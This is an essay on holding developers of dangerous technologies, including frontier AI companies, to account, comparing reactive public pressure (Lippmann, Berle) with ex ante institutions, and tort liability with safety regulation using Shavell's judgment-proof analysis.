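# Holding developers of dangerous technologies to account: public reaction after failure or institutions that act beforehand

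## What it means to hold a developer to account, before and after a failure

Developers of powerful technologies create risks that fall largely on other people. A chemical company decides how much toxic gas to store near a town. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, decides how long to test a model before releasing it to the public. The people who would be harmed seldom take part in these decisions. Societies have two main ways to hold developers to account. They can respond after something goes wrong, through lawsuits, hearings, boycotts and new laws, or they can set up institutions, such as licensing agencies, that examine an activity beforehand and have the power to stop it.

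Societies let most private activity go ahead and step in only after something goes wrong. Waiting takes little time or money, and experience shows where the danger lies. Examining an activity first takes both, even when the activity would have turned out harmless. A line of thought that goes back to the American writers Walter Lippmann and Adolf Berle treats the public's power over companies as latent public authority, unused until something people rely on breaks. It is harder to say whether such power is enough when a single failure might do harm that nobody can compensate for or undo. Answering that question requires a fairly exact idea of what holding someone to account involves.

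### The parts of the relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, here the developer, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum is the person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. It can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

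Transparency alone does not make a developer accountable. A company that posts a risk report on its website becomes accountable only if somebody can question the report and impose consequences when the answers are unsatisfactory. Moore (2014), in *Accountability, Legitimacy, and the Court of Public Opinion*, similarly argues that disclosure laws make it easier to call an organisation to account, but that somebody still has to notice what is disclosed and pursue it.

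Scholars disagree about whether a relation without possible sanctions counts as accountability, and Bovens sides with those who say it does not. For him, sanctions need only be possible, so a regulator that has never fined anyone can still hold companies to account if it has the power to fine them. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish may still secure redress, and because bad publicity can wreck a career without any formal penalty. The forum does not have to impose the consequ­ences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, which leads parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency.

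He is less strict about the obligation. It may be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, but the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. Voluntary safety commitments by technology companies are a borderline case. A company that promises to let outsiders examine its product, but can drop the promise when it becomes inconvenient, is under a weak obligation at best, though the embarrassment of dropping it may sometimes be damaging enough to make the obligation real.

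Bovens was writing mainly about public officials, who hold power because somebody gave it to them, which is not true of most developers. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) contrast a delegation model, in which the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, with a participation model, in which they answer to those whom their actions affect. Multinational firms acquired their power without anyone's authorisation, so an observer who looks only for delegation will miss what their accountability lacks. A chemical company's shareholders can call its managers to account under the delegation model, but the plant's neighbours need the participation model. Under that model, it is hard to decide which affected people should take part. Decisions by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, affect everyone who buys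 petrol, but that does not mean they should all join in its deliberations. The set of affected people is just as hard to bound when a technology's failure could reach any country.

### Accountability or control

According to Grant and Keohane, no one can hold a developer to account for harm that has not happened. Accountability mechanisms "always operate after the fact", by exposing actions, judging them and sanctioning them. Constraints that work earlier are checks and balances, which prevent overreach by requiring actors with different institutional interests to cooperate before a decision can take effect. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. By this definition, an agency that refuses a licence has checked or controlled the developer but has not held it to account.

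Bovens starts from nearly the same view. He calls accountability retrospective and treats control as the wider category, since it includes orders, financial incentives and laws that steer conduct without requiring an explanation. But he does not apply this distinction strictly. He lists a forum's veto among the consequences an actor may face. He also describes parliamentary committees that require ministers to justify their positions before leaving for a council meeting in Brussels. The ministers may have to change those positions if the committee is unconvinced. He gives Denmark's committee on European affairs as an example of an active one. A minister in that situation explains, takes questions, hears a judgment and faces a consequence, all before the council meets.

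Much of the disagreement depends on whether "after" means after the conduct or after the harm. A company that applies to run a plant has already chosen a site, drawn up a design and carried out tests, and the agency judges those choices before any harm occurs. A licence hearing is therefore retrospective in most of the sense Bovens needs, though not all of it, because the agency also judges a plan of operation that nobody has yet carried out. Grant and Keohane's distinction is still useful, because a body that must consent becomes a party to the decision. If the plant later explodes, the agency that approved it will also have to explain itself, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whose failure it was. A court that hears the case afterwards avoids this problem because it took no part in the decision.

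Keohane has not always used the term so narrowly. *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, by Buchanan and Keohane, proposes that states specify proper decision procedures for all drone strikes beforehand and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards. Specifying a procedure is still much less demanding than having to obtain someone's consent.

For dangerous technologies, the most important distinction is whether developers must justify themselves to someone who can say no. Ex ante accountability is a duty to justify a risky activity to a body that can refuse or restrict it before harm occurs. A flat ban on a chemical, or an order to fit a particular valve, is control without accountability if nobody asks the company to explain itself. Under reactive accountability, demands and sanctions begin only after a failure has become visible.

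Reactive accountability can still change what people do beforehand, as Grant and Keohane acknowledge, because the powerful may hold back for fear of sanctions. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?* (1999), describes the same effect in the US Congress's dealings with the agencies it creates. Officials know that Congress can cut a programme or end a career, and they adjust before anyone threatens them. This is called anticipated reaction, restraint that an actor shows because it expects punishment otherwise. Unlike ex ante accountability, it depends on the actor's own estimate of the danger, which no outsider gets to inspect or correct. It therefore does not restrain managers who sincerely but wrongly believe that their product is safe.

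### What sets a forum off, and whether it already exists

People often confuse when a forum acts with what prompts it to act. The best-known treatment, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), distinguishes two styles of congressional oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators go looking for misbehaviour in the agencies. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for complaints from the groups concerned.

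McCubbins explains that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. They spend little time searching for problems, they know from the complaint that constituents care, and they can claim credit for the repair. Voters may not care about a problem that a patrol finds. Relying on alarms is a sensible way to save effort in ordinary administration. It looks worse for rare dangers, because a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone produces few complaints, and the official who removes it gets little credit.

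Fire-alarm oversight can also begin before any damage is done. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), a guide from the Washington think tank, describes it as what Congress does when something has gone really wrong, which treats what triggers oversight and when it happens as the same thing. McCubbins's account separates the two. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce that it is considering a rule, invite comments and respond to the evidence. At any point in that process, while the rule is still a proposal, an interested group can ask members of Congress to intervene. Conversely, a routine inspection can come after the damage, as when an inspector discovers a spill that nobody reported.

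Alarms also depend on who can raise them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call such people sentinels and review work on how they go wrong. Clients of a public service complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when the official wrongly grants one. If a judge dissents too readily in the hope of drawing a higher court's attention, the higher court may stop listening. In elections, Cameron and Gordon argue, a challenger's warning can be very informative only if voters can verify it with almost no effort, since otherwise the incumbent will dismiss it as fake. Warnings about technology companies face much the same problems. Customers who enjoy a risky product have little reason to complain about it, and outsiders who warn of a danger inside a laboratory often have no evidence the public can check.

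Forums also differ in whether they exist before anyone needs them. A court is a permanent body, but in an injury case it does nothing until a victim sues, so a permanent forum does not necessarily act early. A public, by contrast, may form only in response to a particular event. Bovens (2005) allows that a forum may be a "virtual entity" such as the general public. In Moore's account, self-appointed "accountability agents", including campaigners, journalists and associations, press a claim against a company that may have no basis in law, and managers give way because customers, investors or employees might leave. In the late 1990s activists attacked Nike over sweatshop labour at its contractors, though Grant and Keohane note that the company had not necessarily broken any law.

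A public of this kind can impose consequences, but it is much weaker at asking questions because it has no power to demand documents and no fixed membership. Moore also worries that competing claims may produce a babble instead of a judgment. He borrows from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that someone must call a public into existence before it can act on its interests. In principle, this can happen early, while a plant is still being planned, but people then have to organise around a risk they have only been told about.

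### Catastrophic and irreversible failure

A catastrophic failure is one whose harm far exceeds what the responsible actor could compensate. If a leak does $50 million of damage, a company with $5 billion in assets can pay, but a company with $2 million cannot come close. Only the small company's leak is catastrophic, even though the victims' losses are the same. After such a failure, the forum in Bovens's definition can still question and judge the actor, but bankruptcy limits the financial consequences it can impose.

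A failure is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state at any acceptable cost. The company may be able to pay compensation, but the payment does not bring back what people have lost. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so if the term is applied to individuals, it includes ordinary fatal car crashes and becomes too broad to distinguish one kind of failure from another. It is more useful when applied to things that whole populations depend on, such as a fishery or a region's freedom from a crop pest.

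A failure can be catastrophic but partly reversible, or irreversible even though its early damage is small. An explosion at a chemical plant might bankrupt the owner and poison a district, and the state might then rehouse the residents, dig out the soil and treat the injured. After twenty years people may be living there again, though nothing can undo the deaths. By contrast, a technician might wash a self-spreading organism down a drain and cause only a few thousand dollars of damage in the first season, which the laboratory can easily pay. If the organism has established itself, no amount of money will remove it. A leak of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is also irreversible, whatever people end up doing with them, because copies cost almost nothing to make and nobody can recover them all.

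The small losses in the first season are part of the problem. A loss of a few thousand dollars gives a court or a newspaper very little to react to, and by the time the damage is large enough to provoke a reaction, it may be too late to contain the organism.

### Four hard cases

Drug approval before sale clearly fits Bovens's definition. The company must submit evidence, and the agency questions it and can refuse approval. The agency is a standing body that acts before harm, in response to the company's application. Grant and Keohane would class the refusal as a check, but by the definitions above it is ex ante accountability. Patients in the trials have already taken the drug, however, so "before harm" has to mean before harm on the scale of general sale.

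A product recall can be reactive or ex ante accountability, depending on what prompted it. If a regulator orders cars off the road after a dozen brake failures, the accountability is reactive, even though the recall protects drivers who have not yet crashed. If the manufacturer has a standing duty to report defects and justify continued use, and the regulator can act on a defect that has injured nobody, the accountability is ex ante, even though the cars left the factory years ago. "Before" and "after" therefore refer to the harm, not the sale. A company that quietly withdraws a product and answers to no one has been prudent but has not been held to account. A recall is also possible only if the product can be retrieved, which rules it out for an organism that has escaped down a drain.

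Suppose next that two airliners nearly collide and investigators question the crews and the airline. This is a near miss, an event that caused little harm but shows how a much larger harm could occur. The inquiry is reactive because it follows a visible failure, but it comes before a fatal collision. Reactive accountability can therefore come early enough to prevent the larger harm if smaller failures happen first. Investigators often have no power to punish or to ground an aircraft. On Bovens's account, their inquiry can still be a form of accountability if some other body can act on what they find. If none can, the industry may learn a great deal from the inquiry, but the inquiry does not hold the airline to account.

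An insurer's refusal of cover is the most doubtful of the four. The insurer asks how the plant works, inspects it, judges it and declines, much as a licensing agency might. Grant and Keohane recognise market accountability, in which investors and consumers hold firms or governments to account, and their example is capital markets refusing to finance developing countries' governments during financial crises. Lenders who refuse a new loan are protecting themselves against future losses, so the example fits a little awkwardly with the claim that accountability always comes after the fact. The operator usually has no obligation to satisfy the insurer, because it can try another one or run the plant uninsured. If the law makes cover a condition of operating, the operator has to persuade some insurer, and the refusal becomes a form of ex ante accountability. Even then, the insurer judges by its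 own likely losses. If the policy caps the payout at $100 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $200 million or $200 billion.

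## Latent public authority in Lippmann and Berle

Walter Lippmann and Adolf Berle both treated the general public as the final check on private power. The public lacks the inspectors, files and power to refuse that an insurer or a licensing agency has, and most of the time it pays little attention to the companies it depends on. Lippmann, a journalist, worked out in the 1920s what busy outsiders can do about affairs they do not understand. Berle, a corporate lawyer who advised Franklin Roosevelt, spent three decades asking what restrains the managers of very large companies once their shareholders no longer can. "Latent public authority" is a label for the idea they share, though neither man seems to have used the phrase.

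### A reserve of force

Lippmann (1927), in *The Phantom Public*, first published in 1925, started from how little time people have for public affairs, which they follow by reading a newspaper for half an hour a day. The railways of his time published accounts, but hardly anyone read them except some executives, bankers, regulators and representatives of shippers. He did not expect education to solve this problem because he did not think stupidity caused it. Even an expert in one field is an outsider in the next. Insiders can make decisions because of their position, while everyone else has to judge them from a distance.

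Outsiders can take sides. They vote, strike, boycott, applaud or jeer, and each act supports somebody who is already involved. The public does not write a party's platform any more than it builds the car it buys. Lippmann compared an election to a mobilisation for a civil war fought on paper. On this view, the public "intervenes occasionally" for or against the people who govern.

Lippmann's remarks on timing matter most for dangerous technologies. He assumed that members of a public will not see a problem coming much before the crisis is obvious, and will not stay with it long afterwards. They respond to evil only when it is "made manifest by the interruption of a habitual process of life". A strike that stops the trains would rouse them, but bad brakes would not as long as the trains ran on time. People go back to their own business once somebody has found a workable arrangement, whether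 or not it is just. He therefore saw public opinion as a "reserve of force" for use in a crisis.

Lippmann thought the parties directly involved should settle a problem if they can, officials should step in if the parties fail, and the public should intervene only if the officials fail too. He described government as doing continuously and in detail what public opinion does crudely and in bursts, so it would be a mistake to cite him against standing agencies. But he thought officials, though better placed than newspaper readers, are also outsiders to the problems they handle, and he wanted them to help the parties reach terms instead of dictating to them.

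Lippmann proposed tests that let the public decide which side to take without understanding the substance of a dispute. Widespread protest or disobedience is a sign that a rule is not working. In a confused dispute, people should side against the party least willing to submit its whole claim to inquiry. A good new rule makes a breach unmistakable and includes a procedure for changing the rule. He thought the test of inquiry was the most generally useful. It counts against a company that refuses to let anyone examine its plant, but it cannot help the public choose between two companies that both allow inspection. He also conceded that a sincere party may still be wrong.

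### Power that rests on its function

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how the shares of large American companies had scattered among so many people that the managers were in effect in control. Marc Moore and Antoine Rebérioux, in *Corporate Power in the Public Eye*, trace what Berle thought could restrain these managers. He put little trust in markets. A few firms dominated many industries, which weakened competition. By 1968 he was reporting that companies drew more than 60 per cent of their investment capital from their own earnings, so they seldom needed to please investors. He also thought that most very large companies never faced a contest for control.

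In *Power Without Property* (1959), Berle argued that nobody can hold power for long without some idea that justifies it. He thought economic power is justified mainly because someone has to produce and distribute goods and provide employment. A company that uses its power for this purpose can expect cooperation. The limits on this power come from what he called the public consensus, an unwritten set of widely held ideas about which uses of power are wrong. Berle found it in the conclusions of careful professors, the reasoned opinions of specialists, the statements of responsible journalists and, now and then, the speeches of respected politicians. The consensus overlaps with the law, but people can also use it to criticise the law and demand more of the law.

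According to Moore and Rebérioux, Berle thought the consensus took effect in stages. At first, managers restrain themselves because they share the community's ideas or at least know them. He called this the corporate conscience. Managers who breach the consensus lose prestige and public standing, and loyalty inside their organisation weakens. If they still do not change, people with a grievance can get the government to act. Customers who are helpless against a large company still have power as voters, and Berle considered state intervention after a violation a "near-certainty".

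Lippmann and Berle pictured the public differently. Lippmann's public backs one side in other people's quarrels and has no useful view of the merits. Berle thought people had definite ideas about what companies owe them, and that these ideas constantly influenced managers. But the two men roughly agreed on what prompts the public to use its power. For both, the usual trigger is a visible interruption of something people rely on, so a company that keeps delivering has little to fear. In Berle's account, if a company the community relies on withholds supply or exploits its position to raise prices, it can expect the state to step in and perhaps provide the service itself.

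### The steel shortage of 1947 to 1949

Berle described one case to company lawyers in a December 1954 lecture, which survives in draft as *The Large Corporation as an Institution and Some Legal Results*. About 135 corporations then controlled 45 per cent of American manufacturing output, and in many industries two to five of them held well over half of the assets and production. Steel was among the basic industries where this concentration was strongest.

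After the Second World War the large steel companies apparently underestimated how much steel the country would want. When steel ran short, people were unwilling to let the companies decide who should go without. Politicians campaigned on the shortage, and Benjamin Fairless, the president of US Steel, gave speeches defending the industry. In January 1949 President Truman asked Congress to authorise a study of capacity in steel and other scarce products. He also asked for authority to lend money for new plants if the study found a need, and for the government to build plants itself if private industry still fell short. Two days later he told reporters that he had no plan to put the government into the steel business.

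By Berle's figures, the companies then added some thirty million tons of steel capacity in about five years, roughly as much as the whole Soviet Union was producing at the time. Because they met the demand, no legal duty to supply enough steel developed. Berle had no doubt that the state would step in if a shortage returned and the industry did not deal with it promptly, though he admitted that nobody had worked out the legal means.

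The steel case illustrates the theory well, partly because the circumstances were so favourable. A manufacturer waiting for steel notices at once when it doesn't arrive. Only a few companies were to blame, and the remedy was obvious. A mill that opened in 1952 could make up for most of the 1948 shortage.

It is less clear whether the threat caused the expansion. Companies with more orders than they can fill have a commercial reason to build, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, brought military orders and tax relief for new plants. The companies might have built most of the thirty million tons without public pressure, and Berle's total does not show how much the pressure added.

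### How unused power restrains

Steel executives who built mills because they feared government competition would be an example of what the political scientist Carl Friedrich, in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), called the rule of anticipated reactions. Those whose reaction is anticipated have influence without giving an order, and perhaps without knowing that the matter arose. If a minister drops a bill because he expects parliament to reject it, there is no vote, and the record shows no opposition from parliament.

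A weak parliament would also have no record of rejected bills if ministers ignored it and it never stopped them. Counting a public's interventions therefore can't show whether it is powerful or idle. Finding out requires looking at the decisions people in power considered and abandoned, and at their reasons, which they seldom write down.

Lippmann had a version of the same idea. He wrote that when the law works well, public support for it resembles a good bank's gold reserve, which everyone knows is there and nobody needs to draw on. Unlike gold in a vault, however, such power can decay, and a threat that nobody has carried out for thirty years may have lost its force.

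The restraint in the steel case also came only after the shortage had happened and the president had said what he might do about it. The companies acted to end a disturbance that was already under way. A manager deciding whether to replace a corroded valve has much less to go on. He has to estimate the chance that the valve will fail and the chance that the public would punish him if it did, without any warning from a president. Berle's corporate conscience is supposed to cover this earlier stage, but the steel case is not evidence that it does, since whatever conscience the executives had did not prevent the shortage.

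### Six conditions

Neither Lippmann nor Berle stated the conditions under which latent public authority protects people. The conditions below are a reconstruction, based on the steps from a decision to the disturbance it causes and then to a punishment.

1. People notice the disturbance. A missing delivery of steel announces itself. A contaminant that raises a town's cancer rate by a few per cent interrupts nobody's routine, and it may take a statistician to find it.

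2. They trace it to the actor. Concentrated industries make this easier, since a handful of firms is easy to name. It becomes hard when many companies each contribute a little, or when the harm arrives years later. Lippmann worried about this in general terms: in a large interdependent society, he thought, consequences are often so remote and so delayed that nobody promptly discovers an error.

3. The public can still compel the actor. It needs a government that is willing to act and has the legal means. In 1952 Truman did take over the steel mills, to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Compulsion is also hard if people cannot do without the company. Berle's confidence may owe something to his period. Cioffi, in *Fiduciaries, Federalization, and Finance Capitalism*, takes up the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term "countervailing power", meaning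 organised interests that could bargain with one another on roughly equal terms and so kept managers in check. He argues that this power collapsed, with the economic crisis of the 1970s and the takeovers of the 1980s as the turning point.

4. The public acts in time. Berle noted that discriminatory railway rates were a political grievance in 1890 and that by 1910 the federal courts were enforcing a rule against them. He meant this as an example of politics turning into law, but it also shows that the process can take twenty years. Many overcharged shippers could wait that long. If the damage spreads in weeks, a response on that scale arrives when everything is over.

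5. The harm leaves a public able to act and something to repair. Lippmann and Berle both took this for granted. A public that goes home once the parties have found a workable arrangement presupposes that there are still parties, and something left for them to arrange. An irreversible failure rules out the repair, and a sufficiently large one could destroy the courts and parliaments through which people would have punished the company.

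6. The actor expects all this and cares. Otherwise the first five conditions produce punishment without any restraint beforehand. A manager may expect to have retired by then, or may believe that the company will go under anyway unless it takes the risk. Berle's managers could afford a conscience partly because they did not need investors' money. A company that has to keep raising capital has less room for one.

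If a manager gave each of the first five conditions an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent, they would conclude that a disaster had only about a one-in-three chance of ending in effective punishment (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the conditions are not really independent. A spectacular explosion is easy to notice, easy to trace and likely to make a government act, so the chance of effective punishment could be much higher. A slow and diffuse harm may fail most of the conditions at once.

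The fifth condition is also in tension with some of the others. As a disaster gets bigger, people are more likely to notice it and demand action, but less is left to repair. Latent public authority should therefore work best on failures that shock people but that they can survive. Historical cases are needed to test whether publics react even to those failures.

### When power provokes no crisis

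Lippmann himself stated the most awkward objection, that public opinion does not challenge power that causes no crisis, however absolute and unaccountable that power may be. Somebody else has to challenge it first, he wrote, and the public can only come to that person's assistance. Elsewhere in the book he said that the public knows there is a problem only when somebody objects, and that there is a solution when nobody objects any longer. Taken literally, this means that a danger is not a public problem if its future victims have never heard of it.

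A reasonable reply is that the person who objects does not have to be a victim. Suppose an engineer says that a storage tank is unsafe and calls for an independent inspection, and the company refuses. The refusal is the sort of coarse outward sign that the test of inquiry requires, and people who know nothing about tanks can act on it. The disturbance is then a public quarrel instead of an accident, and the public uses its latent authority before anyone is hurt.

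How much this helps depends on whether the engineer knows about the danger, is willing to speak and is believed. The sentinels in fire-alarm oversight often fail to meet one of these conditions. The company can also agree to an inspection but set its scope. Lippmann wanted each side to submit its *whole* claim, but outsiders who cannot judge the tank usually cannot tell whether the inspectors looked at all of it.

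Lippmann would probably have added that a public that went after every hidden evil would be worse, because it would have to attend to everything all the time. He thought that public opinion ends in failure or tyranny when it tries to govern directly. He advised bystanders with no usable test to stay neutral and wait. That is sensible in a labour dispute, where the two sides can return to the table next month, but if the danger is irreversible, waiting lets the company's decision stand. His own sequence, in which officials act before the public does, offers a better answer, but does so by shifting the work from the public to a standing body.

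### Dewey's public

The philosopher John Dewey admired *The Phantom Public* and reviewed it, then wrote *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). The historian Wilfred McClay, in his introduction to a later edition of Lippmann's book, calls Dewey's book an attempt at rebuttal. Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but disagreed with him about what a public is.

Dewey regarded dealings as private when they affect only the people who take part in them. When dealings have serious indirect consequences for people outside, and those people recognise the consequences and want to control them, they form a public. To do this continuously, they need officials who look after their interests. For Lippmann, by contrast, the public in any dispute is whoever happens to take an interest, and it can affect the dispute only by supporting one of the parties.

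In the chemical plant example, the difference is that Dewey's account treats the neighbours as a potential public from the day the company fills the tank, because a leak would reach them. They can organise as soon as they understand this. Dewey thought such understanding would be difficult, because modern industry had produced indirect consequences so large and tangled that the people affected could not find one another. His remedy was better social inquiry, with free circulation of the results. Experts would investigate, but ordinary people would keep a role in judging, much as the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches even though the shoemaker knows how to mend it.

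Dewey's image of the pinching shoe suits bad housing or low wages. It fits a rare disaster less well, because people living near a tank that has not leaked have felt no harm from it, and those who know most about the tank may well work for the company. Lippmann could also ask why anyone who ignores the railways' accounts would read the findings of a social inquiry. Dewey's best reply is that most people would not have to, as long as a residents' association or a government office read them and had the standing to act.

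Lippmann and Dewey are closer here than they first appear, since Lippmann also wanted agencies to gather facts for the people who deal with a problem directly. They still disagree about whom officials should serve. Lippmann wanted officials to help the existing parties reach a settlement, while Dewey wanted them to look after the people who bear the consequences, who may have no part in that settlement. For catastrophic risks Dewey has the stronger argument, because most of the people in danger are not parties to any dispute and do not know that they should be. But his public needs institutions before the harm occurs, so accepting his argument means giving up the idea that dormant power is enough.

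### Whose consensus?

Berle's theory has a different weakness. Moore and Rebérioux, who are sympathetic to him, acknowledge that he never explained what the public consensus demands of any particular type of company. A manager can claim to honour it while a critic accuses him of violating it, and no text settles the matter.

Berle had earlier set a higher standard. In 1932 the law professor Merrick Dodd argued that managers should have some freedom to consider interests beyond those of their shareholders. Berle answered that nobody could abandon the emphasis on profit without first offering a "clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". By 1954, as The New York Review of Books recounted, he was saying that the argument had been settled in Dodd's favour in practice, because managers did consider wider interests and had developed a social conscience. Moore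 and Rebérioux see more continuity here than most readers do, and treat the 1932 position as a stopgap until society had worked out what companies owe it. Even so, a social conscience is not an enforceable scheme, and the public consensus is much looser than the scheme Berle had asked Dodd to supply.

Reviewers had similar complaints about other parts of Berle's work. In *A.A. Berle's Capitalist Revolution*, a review in a Marxist journal, Vance (1955) reported that critics of all types found Berle's 1954 book shallow. Vance himself thought it a mistake to dismiss the book as mere praise of the large corporation. Cioffi finds Berle's ideas about economic planning in the early New Deal contradictory and often vague. Neither criticism was aimed at the public consensus, but both suggest that Berle was better at noticing a force than at explaining exactly what it was.

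A more worrying possibility is that companies shape the consensus. Berle's definition includes ideas held by the corporation and the people who direct it. He needed this to explain why managers restrain themselves, but it also lets them help set the standard by which others judge them. Companies advertise, and they fund researchers, employ specialists and brief journalists, who are largely the people in whose opinions Berle expected to find the consensus. The political scientist Charles Lindblom, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), called the general problem circularity. If business shapes what citizens want, then citizens' control of business is partly business controlling itself. This would not have surprised Lippmann, who, according to McClay, lost faith in public opinion after the American government's propaganda in the First World War showed him how easily officials could manipulate it.

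Berle's view has some merit. A manager who cannot tell exactly where the line is may keep well away from it, and people can invoke an unwritten consensus against conduct that no legislator foresaw. Publicity also has limits when people can check it against their own experience. Fairless could make speeches defending the steel industry, but a manufacturer with an empty yard knew he had no steel. Neighbours cannot check a claim that a plant is safe in the same way, because everything they see before an accident is consistent with it.

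### What Berle's tests leave out

In the 1954 lecture, Berle listed what the American public had come to demand of a concentrated industry. Supply must be adequate, and the price must be acceptable, meaning that people do not feel exploited. The industry must distribute its product without discrimination and give suppliers roughly equal chances at its business. A vaguer demand was that it not unreasonably hinder technical progress. The list does not include safety. Berle expected other demands to follow, such as reasonably stable employment.

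A pesticide company could pass every one of these tests and still endanger a town. It could supply farmers without interruption, keep its price low, sell to everyone on the same terms, treat its suppliers fairly and license its patents. It could also keep a very large tank of a toxic ingredient near the town and put off replacing the pipes for three years. Nothing on Berle's list would lead the public to act against it. The large tank prevents interruptions in supply, and putting off repairs keeps the plant running and the price low, so a more careful competitor might do worse on the same tests.

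The difference will not show up quickly in the companies' records. Suppose the company's plant has a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster each year, and its careful competitor's plant has a 1-in-20,000 chance. The dangerous plant has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without a disaster, against 99.9 per cent for the safe one. Anyone who judges the two by their interruptions will most likely see identical records and conclude that the careful company is overcharging.

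The omission looks strange because one of the industries Berle discussed in his lecture was nuclear power. He mentioned that the Atomic Energy Commission was then dividing its commercial development among large companies, and he offered it as the newest example of an industry growing under a national plan. A reactor could supply plenty of cheap electricity to every customer and pass all of his tests until it failed. The same is true of a frontier AI developer whose models are cheap, available to everyone and improving fast. Its users can judge the product they use every day, but their satisfaction is very poor evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

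Berle could have added safety to the list without changing his theory. Most people think it wrong to endanger a town to save money on pipes, so the public consensus presumably covers safety already. But safety violations are harder to discover than shortages, which buyers notice when they try to buy. To find a bad pipe, somebody has to enter the plant, question the engineers and estimate the chance of a failure.

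Berle suggested two arrangements that go beyond waiting for the public to react. He wanted a forum where a customer, a supplier or perhaps the community could demand relief from an industrial arrangement that proved incomplete or oppressive. But people can demand relief only from something they know about. He also had hopes for companies' in-house lawyers, whom he compared to the clerics who served as the "conscience of the king" in medieval England. These lawyers hear of plans before decisions become hard to change, and can raise objections without being asked. Such a lawyer might well learn about the pipes years before the town did. But he rarely has the power to make the decision, as Berle acknowledged, and he works for the people who put off the repair.

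## Legal liability: deterrence through payment after the harm

Under tort law, injured people can claim damages from whoever harmed them. This may give a chemical company that has put off replacing its pipes a reason to replace them, even if no outsider ever hears about them, because managers can roughly estimate in advance the damages the company would owe if a pipe burst.

Suppose a leak would do $10 million of damage and has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. New pipes costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance. They would reduce the expected damage by $100,000 a year, so a company that has to pay for all the damage would save money by fitting them. If the pipes cost $150,000 a year, the company would keep the old ones, and on these figures that would be the right decision for everyone. Economists say that such a company has internalised the risk, so nobody has to inspect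 the plant or tell the company what to do.

### Shavell's four grounds

To order the right repairs, an agency would have to learn the condition of the pipes at every plant, the price of new ones and the damage a leak would do. Each company already knows most of this about its own plant. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984), an economist at Harvard Law School, gave four grounds for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

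The case for liability is stronger when the company understands the risk better than the authority does. Companies often do, but an agency that collects accident reports from two hundred plants may know more about a rare kind of leak than any of the companies that run them.

Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation. Lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell counts the lawyers, the litigants' time and the running of the courts among their costs, but most risky activity never leads to one. If a thousand plants have one serious leak between them in a year, a court examines the precautions at one plant, while an inspectorate has to visit all of them. Shavell makes this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) for negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than it should have.

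Regulation has an advantage over liability when companies may escape lawsuits. People whose cancer came from a contaminant may never learn the cause or be able to prove it, and the company may have closed by the time they fall ill. If a company expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes, it takes too little care. A court could correct for this by awarding four times the usual damages to victims who do win. This is one traditional argument for punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

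Regulation also works better than liability when a company could not pay for the harm it might do. Weighing all four grounds, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct constraints. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), however, finds that it is generally best to use both tools because each is imperfect. The model assumes that regulators lack perfect information and that injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay in full.

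### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court orders. Its victims do not receive full compensation, and it has less reason to be careful beforehand. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much this reduces the incentive to take care.

Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, h the harm an accident would do and w the injurer's wealth. Society does best if the injurer minimises

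x + p(x)·h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a court cannot collect more than w. Under strict liability, where the injurer owes damages however careful it was, an injurer who cares only about expected costs minimises

x + p(x)·min(h, w).

A developer facing liability spends on care until another dollar would reduce its expected payment by less than a dollar. If its wealth is a tenth of the harm, it can pay for only a tenth of the harm, so it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm.

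A hypothetical firm worth $10 billion sells a product with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. This would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year (0.5 per cent of $100 billion), so the safeguard would be worth its cost to society. But it would reduce the firm's own expected payment by only $50 million (0.5 per cent of $10 billion), so the firm declines to buy it, even if its managers accept all these figures. Under strict liability, the firm would need to be worth $40 billion before the safeguard paid for itself.

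A negligence rule deters somewhat better, as Shavell noted, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. If the court would certainly treat the missing safeguard as negligence, buying it would remove the whole 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, which is worth $100 million a year. That is twice as much as under strict liability, but the firm would still have to be worth $20 billion for the safeguard to be worth buying.

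Limited wealth also affects whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity at all. Without the safeguard, the product causes $1 billion of expected harm a year, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million of that. If it earns $300 million a year before damages, it will go ahead. Unless customers gain far more than they pay, society as a whole would be better off if the firm stopped.

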